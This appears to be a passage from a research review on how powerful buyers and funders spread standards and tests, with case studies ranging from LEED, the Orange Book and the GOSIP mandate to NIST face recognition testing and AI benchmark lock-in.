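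Guler and colleagues measured their explanatory variables a year before the outcome to rule out reverse causation, since a country's certificates in 1997 could not have caused its partners' certificates in 1996. But the lag does not rule out a third party that influenced both. This problem is especially likely with role equivalence, because countries that export the same goods tend to have the same multinational customers, and a new demand from those customers would increase certificates in all of those countries.

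The usual remedy is to include a separate term for each year, which removes anything that affects every country equally. Guler and colleagues used a single growth trend instead. In their simplest model, certificates grew by about 59% a year for reasons the other variables did not explain. With the full set of explanatory measures, this fell to about 7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They took this to mean that the growth had spread through trade networks. But both network measures are built from other countries' past certificates, which were rising almost everywhere, so the measures may also reflect growth with a common cause. Even a term for each year would not have accounted for demand confined to one industry.

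More convincing evidence comes from a change that directly affects only some organisations, because researchers can then observe what the others do. Public purchasing rules are fairly close to this kind of change.

### Purchasing rules as a cause: green buildings in California

When a city requires a standard for its own buildings, private developers may also adopt it more often, even though the rule does not bind them. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, tried to measure this spillover for Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), a standard run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. LEED awards points for features that range from bicycle racks to the clean-up of polluted land, and a higher total earns a higher grade. Developers register a project early to declare their intent and receive the certificate after construction.

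By 2008, 40 California cities had adopted a green building policy. Irvine, for example, required LEED certification for new public buildings over 5,000 square feet. Cities with these policies were larger, richer, better educated and more environmentally minded than those without, so they would probably have had more private LEED buildings even without the policies.

Simcoe and Toffel matched cities that had a policy with similar cities that did not. They started with data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008 and excluded the four largest, which had no counterparts in the state, and seven whose policies also applied to private builders. They grouped the remaining cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a proxy for environmental preferences. A city with a policy stayed in the analysis only if its group also contained a city without one, which excluded Oakland, Berkeley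 and Ventura. The final comparison had 26 cities with a policy and 180 without.

Within each cell, the cities without a policy together counted as much as those with one. If a cell held two cities with a policy and ten without, each of the ten received a weight of 0.2. After this step the two groups no longer differed significantly in income, education or solar installations, none of which Simcoe and Toffel had used for the matching. This is reassuring, but with only 26 cities in one group, a real difference could easily go undetected.

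They next estimated how many more private buildings developers had registered by 2008 for each year a policy had been in force. They did the same for 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city that did, comparing them with 291 matched cities. They also counted LEED Accredited Professionals, the architects, engineers and others who had passed an exam on the standard.

| Extra adoption per year of the policy | Cities with a policy | Neighbouring cities |
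|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| The same, relative to the average total | 30% | 12% |
| Accredited professionals | 9.2 | 0.7 |
| The same, relative to the average total | 22% | 10% |

On these estimates, a city whose policy was three years old would have about six more private registrations than a similar city without a policy. The policies also added 0.56 government registrations a year, so each extra government registration came with nearly four extra private ones.

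Simcoe and Toffel obtained the 30% figure by dividing 2.1 registrations a year by 7.4, the average total per city over all eight years. The figure therefore does not measure the rise in the yearly registration rate, and the count of 2.1 buildings is safer to quote.

#### Threats to the estimate

The main estimate compares different cities, and matching can remove only measured differences between them. For example, local architects might have lobbied the council for a policy while also promoting LEED to private clients. The city would then have had more private LEED buildings even if the council had rejected the policy.

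Simcoe and Toffel therefore ran a stricter test, comparing the change in each city from before to after the policy with the change in matched cities. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between cities, measured or not. The estimated effect on private registrations was substantial but not statistically significant in the cities that adopted a policy, while it was significant in the larger group of neighbours. A null result from 26 cities does not refute the spillover, but it means the headline estimate depends heavily on the quality of the matching.

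Registrations of private green buildings might also rise in a city with a policy because officials speed up permits for them, not because of spillover from the city's purchasing. Officials in a neighbouring city without a policy have less reason to do this, yet registrations rose there too, which makes this explanation less likely.

But neighbouring cities share newspapers and a regional economy, so growing local interest in green building could have produced both the policy in one city and the registrations in the cities around it. Simcoe and Toffel checked whether adoption was already rising faster before the policies began. They found no sign of this for registrations, but professionals in neighbouring cities were already gaining accreditation faster than those in the matched cities. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate before the vote may have alerted these professionals, though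 a regional trend would produce much the same pattern.

#### Why private developers followed

A purchasing rule might spread a standard by publicizing it, by making compliance cheaper, or by breaking a deadlock in which developers wait for architects who know the standard while architects wait for clients who want it. If publicity were the reason, the rule's effect on adoption should be larger where people already preferred green products, but Simcoe and Toffel found no consistent sign of that. If existing suppliers were cutting prices, the effect should be larger in small cities, where competition is weak, but it was, if anything, larger in big ones.

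That leaves the deadlock, which is a version of the network effects described earlier with two groups instead of one. It requires that more accredited professionals lead to more LEED buildings, and vice versa. A simple correlation cannot separate the two effects, so Simcoe and Toffel used instrumental variables, which are factors that shift one side and affect the other only through that shift.

To estimate how accredited professionals influence buildings, the study used policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away, on the reasoning that these policies prompt architects to gain accreditation and that architects work over a wide area. The median distance between a building site and the office of its architect or contractor was 28 miles. The study estimated that multiplying the number of nearby professionals by about 2.7 added 0.56 private registrations to a city's total. To estimate the reverse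 influence, it used the amount of new construction in a city. By that estimate, each private registration produced three more accredited professionals.

Both effects were positive, which Simcoe and Toffel say is necessary for a deadlock but does not prove one. The first estimate would be wrong if distant policies affected developers by another route, such as through property companies that build across the region. The second would be wrong if a building boom gave professionals other reasons to seek accreditation.

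The timing fits the theory of network effects less well. The theory predicts that uptake will jump once it passes a threshold, but Simcoe and Toffel generally found no sudden step when a policy began, only a gap that widened each year. This is at most mild evidence against the theory, because buildings take a long time to plan and averaging over many cities would blur jumps that came at different times.

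#### How far the result travels

Simcoe and Toffel are cautious about extending their findings to other markets. Government is an unusually large customer for construction, and it accounts for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair. LEED was just becoming the dominant standard at the time. Several studies found that certified buildings earned 3 to 5% more in rent, so a developer who adopted LEED after the city did could expect to profit. A company that asks its AI supplier for a safety benchmark may see no such return, particularly if the harm being tested for would fall on other people.

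The closest parallel they cite is a 2010 study by Kenneth Corts, which found that when governments bought vehicles able to run on ethanol, more local filling stations began to sell it. In both cases, public demand led other businesses to supply something that private buyers could also use. Eugene Choi found in the same year that more commercial buildings adopted LEED in cities with measures such as faster reviews for green proposals, but those measures rewarded private developers directly. *How government green procurement incentivises corporate green innovation?* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines innovation by companies in China rather than certification to a common standard, so it is not a replication of the Californian result.

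Simcoe and Toffel warn that spillovers from public buyers could lock a market into a poor standard, especially one that an industry wrote to head off stricter regulation. In LEED's case, they could not tell whether the cities had locked in LEED over its main rival, the Energy Star label, or whether public and private builders had settled on the most popular standard.

### What a certificate count leaves out

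Simcoe and Toffel counted LEED registrations, which record an intention to certify, because certificates arrive two to three years later and anecdotal evidence suggested that few registered buildings failed to earn certification. They did not measure whether the extra buildings benefited the environment, and LEED scores depend more on design features than on the energy a building later uses. They cite a study in which 121 certified buildings used 25 to 30% less energy than the national average for comparable projects, but the owners had volunteered their data, and owners of wasteful buildings had little reason to do so.

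ISO 9000 in Japan is a starker case. Guler and colleagues report that Japanese firms held 434 certificates in 1993 and 8,613 in 1998, a twentyfold increase that would appear as rapid diffusion in any statistical model. However, Cornelia Storz's 2007 research on Japan found that many certificates were "empty shells" of the kind described earlier. Because certificates can be empty in this way, Guler and colleagues limit their claims to certificates.

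If the share of empty certificates were the same everywhere, a count would still rank countries correctly, but it can mislead when the reason for adoption also affects how much firms change their work. Suppose 1,000 firms in one country get certified because they want to improve their work, and 80% of them change it. In another country, 2,000 firms get certified because foreign customers demand it, and 30% change anything. The second country has twice as many certificates but only 600 firms that work differently, against 800 in the first. A study of the count would correctly find that customers' demands spread the certificate, but this finding would not show that they spread the practice.

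### Why AI tests have no such dataset

No comparable dataset yet exists for AI tests, largely because no office is responsible for compiling one. The ISO survey could count certificates because accredited registrars issue them, and the Green Building Council lists LEED projects in a public database. AI benchmarks can be run without a registrar's permission, developers choose which scores to publish, and a company that tests a product privately before buying it may leave no public record. Researchers can count mentions of a benchmark in papers, but this measures how often researchers report it, not what buyers or regulators require.

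Data on non-adopters is as important as data on adopters, and even harder to find. Simcoe and Toffel could compare 26 cities that had a policy with 180 that did not because they had a complete list of Californian cities and could look up which had one. For AI tests, a researcher would need a list of organisations that could have required a test, including those that considered it and declined. The list would also have to show which version of the test each adopter used, and with what settings.

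Better records would help only so much in studying frontier developers, because there are so few of them. A new law or a widely reported accident could affect them all in the same month, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Public buyers are a more promising subject because there are thousands of them, many publish their tenders, and new purchasing rules often bind some agencies before others or apply only above a certain contract value. A researcher could record which tenders mention a test before and after such a rule, then check whether private buyers in the same market begin to ask for it. To measure depth, the researcher would also need the losing bids and their scores, which would show whether the test ever changed who won.

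## Histories of government-backed tests and technical standards, successful and failed

Histories of single cases are better than counts of adopters at revealing details such as products that an agency bought but never installed. In four well-known cases, the US government was the powerful buyer. Two of these, computer performance benchmarks and NIST's face recognition tests, became ordinary purchasing tools. The other two, the Orange Book (a Defense Department scheme for rating secure computers) and a federal mandate for a family of network protocols, fell short of their main aims even though formal purchasing rules backed them.

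### Performance benchmarks for hardware

*The Evolution of Benchmarking as a Computer Performance Evaluation Technique* (1985), by Byron Lewis and Albert Crews, is the older history cited earlier on public buyers' heavy use of benchmarks. Benchmarks gave an agency a comparison it could defend to a losing bidder, but they made buying expensive. If each agency chose its own programs, a vendor bidding for ten contracts might have to adapt and run ten sets of programs.

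A published benchmark could spread that cost over many sales if vendors all ran it the same way, but at first they did not. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and colleagues described DebitCredit, a test based on bank transactions, and vendors soon published scores from versions that left out the harder parts. Eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988 to set common rules, and it issued its first benchmark a year later. Vendors had to disclose the full configuration and its price as well as its speed, so buyers could compare cost per unit of performance.

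Workstation makers founded what became the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), also in 1988. Its first suite contained ten programs, including a compiler and a circuit simulator. Each program's ratio was its running time on a reference machine divided by its running time on the machine being tested, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios. A computer that ran five of the programs 8 times as fast as the reference machine and the other five 18 times as fast would score 12, the square root of 8 × 18.

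Vendors quickly found weaknesses in both tests. One of SPEC's ten programs multiplied matrices, and compiler writers found a way to rearrange its work so that it ran several times faster. A ninefold gain on one program out of ten raises the geometric mean by about 25%, even if the other nine run no faster. SPEC dropped the program from its next suite in 1992. In 1993, a consulting firm accused the database company Oracle of adding a feature solely to raise its TPC score, and the council banned such "benchmark specials" later that year.

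The practice of letting vendors write the tests that rank them probably survived, despite the apparent conflict of interest, because the vendors were rivals and each had a reason to expose the others' tricks. They also kept revising the tests, which fits Botzem and Dobusch's argument that a standard spreads more readily when its writers can respond to its users.

Public buyers could adapt SPEC's benchmarks to their own work. In 2009, the European physics laboratory CERN and its partner computing centres adopted a measure built from the C++ programs in a SPEC suite, because scores on those programs tracked how fast computers ran physics software. CERN then compared server bids by price per unit of this score, so the benchmark helped determine which bid won.

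Public purchasing came first, but it may not have been necessary for the test to spread. Private customers also wanted comparable figures, and vendors with fast machines wanted to prove their speed. The case is better evidence that a test can spread when buyers and sellers both gain from it than that government demand caused it to spread.

### NIST's face recognition tests

Government had a larger part in testing face recognition, because it owned photographs that a private tester would have struggled to collect. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress told NIST to develop a technical standard for checking the identity of visa applicants. In 2002, NIST and its partners tested ten companies' products on about 121,000 images of 37,000 people from State Department visa files.

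Developers now submit compiled software to NIST free of charge. NIST runs it on its own computers, using images that developers never see and so cannot use to train their software. In 2017, NIST switched to continuous testing for one-to-one matching, the kind that compares a traveller with a passport photograph. A company can submit a new algorithm every few months instead of waiting years for the next round, and NIST adds the result to a public table.

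NIST reports false matches and missed matches together because a developer can reduce either one by accepting more of the other. Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and counts the pair as a match if the score is above some threshold. A lower threshold produces more false matches between different people, and a higher one misses more true matches. NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold to produce a fixed rate of false matches, such as one in 100,000, and reports how many true matches the algorithm misses. Without the fixed rate, software could avoid missing any true matches by counting every pair as a match.

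The published rates also showed buyers how quickly the technology was changing. When NIST tested algorithms on a large database in 2018, the best one failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% for the best one in 2014. In 2019, NIST published results for 189 algorithms by demographic group. Many had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others.

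Vendors advertise their rankings in NIST's face recognition test, and US Customs and Border Protection has cited the results to defend the algorithm it uses at airports. A 2022 Virginia law on police use of face recognition bars the state's purchasing division from approving a product that NIST has not evaluated. The algorithm must also have found at least 98% of true matches on a relevant dataset in a NIST report, with minimal variation in performance between demographic groups.

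This is a pass/fail requirement based on a published score, but the law sets no maximum for false matches. The purchasing division still has to choose which of NIST's thresholds to apply, and a lenient choice would let weaker products through. NIST tests only the algorithm, while police use it in a system that includes cameras, a database and officers who decide what to do with a match. A product can pass and still perform badly with blurred images from a shop's security camera.

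These tests had several advantages that made them easy to adopt, almost none of which the Orange Book shared. They cost vendors little, vendors could get results for new software quickly, and the error rates were directly relevant to what buyers wanted to know. NIST also left the decision to the buyer, so an airport and a police force could use the same table with different thresholds.

### The Orange Book

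By 1970, the US military wanted computers that many people could share, including people without clearance to see everything stored on them. An Air Force transport command, for example, wanted to keep data on occasional classified missions on a machine that uncleared staff also used. The Defense Department first paid researchers to build secure systems. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how the department decided in the late 1970s to evaluate commercial products against published criteria instead.

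The US Department of Defense created an evaluation centre at the National Security Agency in 1981, and the centre published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. It ranked products from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In the C classes, users controlled who could read their files, and C2 also required the system to record what each user did. From B1 upward, the system had to enforce mandatory access control, which meant labelling information by its classification and stopping any program from copying secret data to where an uncleared user could read it. A1 also required formal verification of the design.

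The centre expected vendors to get their existing products evaluated at C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military really wanted. Staff called B1 "training wheels". By 1990, however, only two general-purpose operating systems had completed evaluations at B2 or above. Vendors had completed 12 evaluations at C2, some of them for new versions of the same product.

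#### Why vendors stopped climbing

Lipner attributes the shortage of high-rated products mainly to a lack of demand. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a security consultancy rather than keep selling it. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products.

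Suppose a vendor spends $20 million developing a separate high-security product, and 400 government offices buy it. Each office has to cover $50,000 of the development cost. If the vendor instead spends $5 million adding C2 features to a standard product that sells 100,000 copies, the added cost is $50 per copy. A buyer with enough purchasing power to get the C2 features may therefore still be unable to get the high-security product.

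The technology also disappointed its intended users. A naval experiment with military messaging found a system based on the favoured model of mandatory security almost unusable. Developers could make such systems workable by exempting certain trusted programs from the rules, but this weakened the mathematical case for security. MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997) reports that nobody could in practice eliminate covert channels, which are indirect ways to leak information, such as varying how busy a disk is so that another program can read the pattern.

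Vendors also found it hard to predict how their products would be rated under the criteria. An early draft had listed IBM's RACF, a security add-on, as a likely C2 product. RACF received only C1 in 1984, apparently because it could not guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought fixing this would slow the system too much, but a competing product included the protection and earned C2.

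Other disputes were about what the criteria meant. The people who wrote them had worked together for years, and the evaluators who applied them did not always share their understanding. Between 1985 and 2000, vendors and evaluators posted more than 2,500 entries about interpretation in an online forum. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were demanding extensive design documents even at C2 and B1, and vendors hired people to write them although their programmers did not use them, an example of what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

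Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before publication and had worked for Digital, so he is well informed but not neutral about the evaluators. His claim that demand was missing is easier to accept than his account of the arguments, because two large companies abandoned finished or nearly finished products.

#### "C2 by '92"

The centre responded by promoting a lower class, C2, under the slogan "C2 by '92". A national policy of July 1987 gave agencies five years to bring certain shared systems up to C2. Lipner describes the policy as requiring agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems.

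Lipner concludes that the initiative worked, because the number of evaluated products grew markedly. In his yearly totals, however, most of the growth came after the 1992 deadline. Vendors completed 30 evaluations from 1984 through 1992, including only 6 in 1992, and 46 from 1993 through 1998, including 17 in 1994. These figures cover all classes and include repeat evaluations, so they cannot isolate the effect of the policy. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above.

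Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, and government customers soon had difficulty finding a commercial operating system that had not been evaluated. Agencies could therefore meet the C2 requirement without changing what they bought. The requirement may still have changed what vendors built, since the features it demanded are now common, but Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

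A rating could also cover a product in a form that nobody used. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* points out that the classes were designed for standalone computers, but by the 1990s most computers were on networks. Microsoft earned a C2 rating for Windows NT 3.5 in 1995, but the rating covered the system without network connections. The next rated version, Windows NT 4.0, went on sale in 1996. It received its rating in December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 replaced it in stores, so a buyer who insisted on the rating would have had to buy old software.

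The evaluation centre accepted only US vendors, and other countries set up competing schemes. Companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic then had to be evaluated twice. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both the Orange Book and its European rival at the end of the 1990s. Evaluations under the new scheme were much like the old ones at first, and independent researchers soon showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014, the US body that had taken over from the evaluation centre announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not provide enough security to justify their cost.

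### The federal mandate for OSI

Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense whose name is on the C2 policy, signed a memo in the same month that committed the Defense Department to a different standard, which did much worse.

Computers on a network need shared rules, called protocols, for addressing, sending and checking data. In the 1980s, two families of protocols competed to connect machines from different manufacturers. Defense Department researchers had developed TCP/IP, the basis of today's internet, while international standards bodies were developing the more comprehensive Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Most governments favoured OSI. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) says that the internet as people know it would never have appeared if OSI had succeeded.

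The US plan began in September 1986, when the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988) brought agencies together to write a common purchasing specification. *The NBS in Action*, from History of Computer Communications, reports that 19 government organisations took part and that the Defense Department was a major contributor. In his memo, Latham promised that the department would accept OSI alongside its own protocols once the specification became a federal standard. OSI was to become the only mandatory protocol family two years after that.

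#### What the rule required

The result was the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), published in August 1988. IETF's *Explaining the role of GOSIP* gives August 1990 as the date it would become a procurement requirement, and the revised text in NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) gives the day as 15 August. GOSIP "shall be used by Federal Government agencies when acquiring computer networking products and services" with functions equivalent to those in the profile.

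The head of an agency could waive the rule if compliance would harm the agency's mission or cause a major financial loss that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. The agency made this decision itself, and its head could act without a written request. But each waiver had to include written reasons, and the agency had to notify two congressional committees and publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. These requirements made an "easy waiver" harder than the phrase suggests, and it isn't clear how many agencies went through the process.

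They often had no need to, because another clause allowed agencies, "for the indefinite future", to buy network products in addition to those in GOSIP, including proprietary ones. An agency could therefore buy an OSI product to satisfy the rule and a TCP/IP product to run its network. *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022) quotes a history describing administrators who kept operating TCP/IP networks and pointed out that the mandate covered only procurement.

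Participants' memories differ on the minimum an agency had to do to comply. One participant in an internet history mailing list recalled that OSI software only had to be available for the equipment an agency bought. In *OSI*, a reply in the same discussion, Brian recalled hearing that an agency had to order and pay for the software but did not have to open the box. Both stories are second-hand but consistent with the text of the rule.

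Because of the loophole, federal purchases of OSI software could grow without making OSI more useful to the next agency, since software that is bought but never used adds nobody to the OSI network. Likewise, in the earlier example of network effects, a buyer that requires four developers to report a test makes reporting worthwhile for a fifth only if the four actually report.

#### What agencies used instead

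Agencies mostly used TCP/IP, which already worked and connected them to others. An agency that exchanged data with eight offices over TCP/IP and two over OSI would lose more than it gained by switching to OSI, unless it also paid for a gateway to translate between the two. Even the Corporation for Open Systems, which vendors and users supported to promote OSI, chose TCP/IP for its internal network in 1987 because its supplier, Sun Microsystems, did not yet offer OSI.

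OSI products were still scarce after the mandate took effect. Almost two years later, in June 1992, NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* advised users on choosing a strategy because complete open solutions were still unavailable. When NIST set up a panel to review the policy in 1993, it acknowledged that OSI had fewer commercial products than the internet protocols. Only the OSI standards for electronic mail and directories saw much use as a result of government mandates.

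Bradner (1994), in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, described the panel's task as explaining why use of TCP/IP had kept growing although the government had officially chosen GOSIP. He added that the people who had to make networks work had been "voting with their designs" for some time. Nineteen organisations had helped write GOSIP, but they had not necessarily sent the people who would have to run it. Gerard Mulvenna, who worked on the programme at the National Bureau of Standards, said at the time that senior defence officials supported OSI, while some people at lower levels might prefer the status quo.

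#### How the mandate ended

The review panel had nine members from eight parts of the government and met eight times between October and December 1993. NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*, which panel member Milo Medin presented in March 1994, report 81 comments on the draft. American organisations favoured it by two to one, while foreign ones opposed it by three to one, and most standards organisations were strongly critical. Few federal agencies commented.

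The panel concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. It recommended that agencies choose protocols based on technical merit and the market as well as their status as standards. In his slides, Medin argued that agencies should have more discretion but answer for their results, and predicted that networks would converge through "market forces, not Government fiat". In *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179* (Medin, 1994), he urged internet engineers to write to NIST in support of the change.

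NIST removed the requirement in May 1995. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) replaced the words "shall be used" with a recommendation to use open, voluntary standards, which now included the internet protocols. NIST later gave the panel's reason, which was that no single solution could meet agencies' networking needs.

Medin and Bradner both worked on the internet protocols and welcomed the end of the mandate, so their explanation may be too favorable to their side. But NIST had backed OSI, and its own bulletins describe the same lack of products. A stricter rule might have produced more OSI networks, but it might also have cut agencies off from the universities and contractors that used TCP/IP, giving agency heads a strong case for a waiver.

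### Guidelines that doctors did not follow

GOSIP's supporters could blame missing products, but doctors frequently fail to provide the treatments that medical guidelines recommend, even though these treatments are usually available and the guidelines often have good evidence behind them. *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (Elizabeth McGlynn and colleagues, 2003) checked the medical records of 6,712 adults in 12 metropolitan areas against 439 indicators of good care, such as whether a patient received a particular drug after a heart attack. Expert panels had drawn the indicators from guidelines and research. Patients received 54.9% of the care that the indicators called for.

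Patients received about 79% of recommended care for cataracts, about 65% for high blood pressure, and about 11% for alcohol dependence. Differences in the strength of the scientific evidence cannot easily explain this range, because the panels had chosen indicators they considered valid for each condition.

Doctors depart from guidelines partly because they have professional discretion. Hospital managers rarely check each treatment decision, and a doctor can usually give a reason for the departure. A 1999 review by Michael Cabana and colleagues, *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*, found many other barriers, including doctors who had never heard of the guideline, doubted that it would help, or lacked the time or equipment. McGlynn and colleagues' figure therefore does not measure deliberate refusal, and some of the care it counts as missing may have been given but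 not recorded.

Doctors sometimes have good reason to depart from guidelines to suit a patient, but this could hardly explain a 45% gap across thousands of patients.

### One company, two results

Kurt Sandholtz's *Making Standards Stick* (2012) compares two divisions of one company that had both adopted ISO 9000. One division made the standard part of its daily work, while staff in the other kept up the paperwork and worked much as before. Because the divisions had the same parent company and the same standard, outside pressure cannot easily explain the difference.

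Sandholtz found that how well ISO 9000 stuck in a division depended largely on how the division turned the standard's broad clauses into local rules. Rules stuck better when the people who had to follow them had helped write them. This makes sense because ISO 9000 leaves the content of a company's procedures open. Engineers can write procedures that suit their work, while an administrator may write ones that look good to an auditor.

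Comparing two divisions of the same company holds more constant than comparing different companies could, but it still involves only two divisions. They may have differed in managers, products or workload, and a willing workforce may be more likely both to help write the rules and to follow them.

### When adoption departs from the expected pattern

One would expect most suppliers that depend on a strong buyer to adopt its standards, and a profession to be more willing to follow a rule when good evidence supports it. These cases suggest several conditions under which one or both expectations fail.

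| Condition | Evidence for it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Products change faster than certification | Windows NT 4.0 received its Orange Book rating just before its replacement went on sale. | It rests on one scheme. Vendors still completed more evaluations in the mid-1990s. |
| A cheaper rival is already installed | Agencies kept TCP/IP during the OSI mandate. | It rests on one case here, though QWERTY is a similar story. OSI also lacked products. |
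| The buyer is too small a part of the market | Vendors abandoned high-security products but submitted their standard ones for C2. | Commercial customers might have rejected mandatory controls at any price. |
| Waivers or exemptions are easy | GOSIP let agencies buy other protocols as well. | It rests on one case. The number of waivers is unclear, and the broad exemption probably mattered more. |
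| Professionals have discretion | Doctors gave about 55% of recommended care, and network administrators kept the protocols they preferred. | Ignorance, lack of time and poor records also contributed to the medical result. |
| Users did not help write the rule | ISO 9000 changed work in the division where staff helped to shape it. | It rests mainly on one pair of divisions. Agencies helped to write GOSIP and still avoided it. |

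GOSIP does not necessarily contradict Sandholtz, because it may matter whether the eventual users write the rules or an organisation merely has a representative on the committee. But that explanation came after the result, so it needs testing on cases where researchers do not yet know the outcome. The hardware benchmarks do not settle the question either, because the vendors being tested wrote them and buyers were mostly not involved.

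The buyer's share of the market is probably the best-supported condition. It explains why, within a single scheme, the same government, evaluators and vendors produced many C2 ratings but very few at B2 or above, though the two classes also differed in usefulness and cost.

Famous cases are a poor sample for judging how common these conditions are. Historians write about OSI because it lost to the internet, and about the Orange Book because so many people had invested in it. Few people write about purchasing standards that agencies adopted without complaint or that disappeared unnoticed. Almost all the technical cases here also come from American computing, and insiders wrote much of the record.

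A feature can also appear in every famous failure because it is common among successes too. Suppose 90 of 100 federal mandates allow waivers, and waivers have no effect on success. A historian who picks two failures at random will find waivers in both about 81% of the time and may conclude that waivers caused the failures.

Waivers alone cannot explain why GOSIP failed, because its waiver clause was standard wording for federal computing standards. The 1993 edition of the Data Encryption Standard allowed waivers on the same two grounds, yet that standard spread far beyond the government and became common in banking. NIST and its predecessor issued well over 100 standards in the same series. A researcher could learn more by recording the exemptions, the competing technology already in use, and the later adoption of each standard than by studying the two or three that became famous.

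## Studies of AI research: how a benchmark becomes the default and loses that place

AI benchmarks usually become standard among researchers before any buyer or regulator requires them. Anyone publishing a new method or launching a new model needs a comparison that others will accept, and the easiest benchmark to defend is the one everybody used last year.

AI benchmarking began with a powerful funder, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA paid for much of the early research on AI, and researchers repeatedly promised it more than they delivered. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives the example of a 1966 project in which students were supposed to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. In the late 1980s, DARPA began setting researchers a precisely defined problem, giving them all the same training data, and testing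 their programs on unseen data. DARPA had the authority and money to make this normal, so AI benchmarking became established partly through what DiMaggio and Powell called coercive pressure.

Researchers also had their own reasons to keep using the same benchmark. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that one rich institution can pay to collect and label the data, which lets poorer groups take part. A single agreed score also lets researchers easily see which method is ahead without waiting for peer review.

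### From release to default

A benchmark often first appears alongside a new model. If the model becomes popular, anyone who claims to have built a better one has to compare the two, and the simplest way is to run the same test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, which reviews about 100 critical studies, describes how a benchmark can become widely cited as a side effect, even if its creators never expected it to become a standard.

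Two of the review's examples come from work on images. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became the main test of image recognition after its annual competition succeeded beyond expectations. In 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won by a wide margin, and later networks had to beat it on the same photographs. The older test picture, "Lena", is part of the November 1972 *Playboy* centrefold. According to the most credible account, researchers needed an image and somebody happened to walk in with a recent issue of the magazine. Engineers went on testing image-processing methods on the picture for decades.

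Researchers who cite a benchmark also review each other's papers, so they come to expect its score. According to the review, researchers routinely report results on dominant benchmarks even when a more specific test would suit their problem better. For example, a researcher with a new method for detecting crop disease might have to report how well it recognises dog breeds.

Leaderboards then reduce the comparison to a ranking. *State-of-the-Art*, Alexander Campolo's study of benchmarking culture, discusses GLUE, a set of nine language tests whose overall score is a simple average. A model that scores 90 on eight of the tests and 45 on the ninth gets 85 overall, the same as a model that scores 85 on all nine. Someone choosing between them for the ninth task could not tell from the ranking which is better at it.

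The last step in making a benchmark the default comes when companies report its scores in their launch announcements, which researchers then use to choose benchmarks for their own work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), for example, selected some of the benchmarks it checked for errors because they appeared in at least two of five recent release reports. It assumed that developers had chosen these benchmarks independently, which is doubtful because companies read their rivals' announcements and may copy their choices.

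By this stage the lock-in described earlier makes the test hard to replace, and the test may also have influenced which methods survive. According to the review, Koch and David Peterson argue that several older approaches to machine learning faded after about 2014 partly because benchmarks favoured deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. Deep learning might well have displaced them anyway, since it also worked better on many practical problems.

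### Counts of dataset use in research papers

Koch and colleagues tested whether researchers were converging on fewer datasets. They used Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets that appear in them. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets across 133 research tasks, such as sentiment analysis.

For each task, Koch and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. The coefficient is the average difference in use between pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. A value of 0 means researchers use every dataset equally, and a value of 1 means they use only one. They also multiplied the result by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of datasets, because the measure can be biased in small samples.

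By 2020, the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets would have this coefficient if one dataset accounted for 68% of uses and the other four for 8% each. After adjusting for each task's size, age and other lasting traits, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was smaller in language research, where even the direction of the trend depended on the statistical model. The finding is therefore weakest for language systems, which have since become the most important commercially.

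Researchers sometimes borrowed a dataset from another task even when their own had a suitable one. For most tasks, they had created more datasets than they had imported, yet in most of these tasks the majority of papers used imported ones. A small number of elite institutions had introduced the dominant datasets. By June 2021, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses in the catalogue.

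These counts have two weaknesses. The catalogue found many papers by keyword search, so it sometimes recorded a mention as a use, although Koch and colleagues removed cases where the paper and the dataset had no task in common. The counts also exclude datasets used only by their creators, and including them would have made the distribution look even more unequal.

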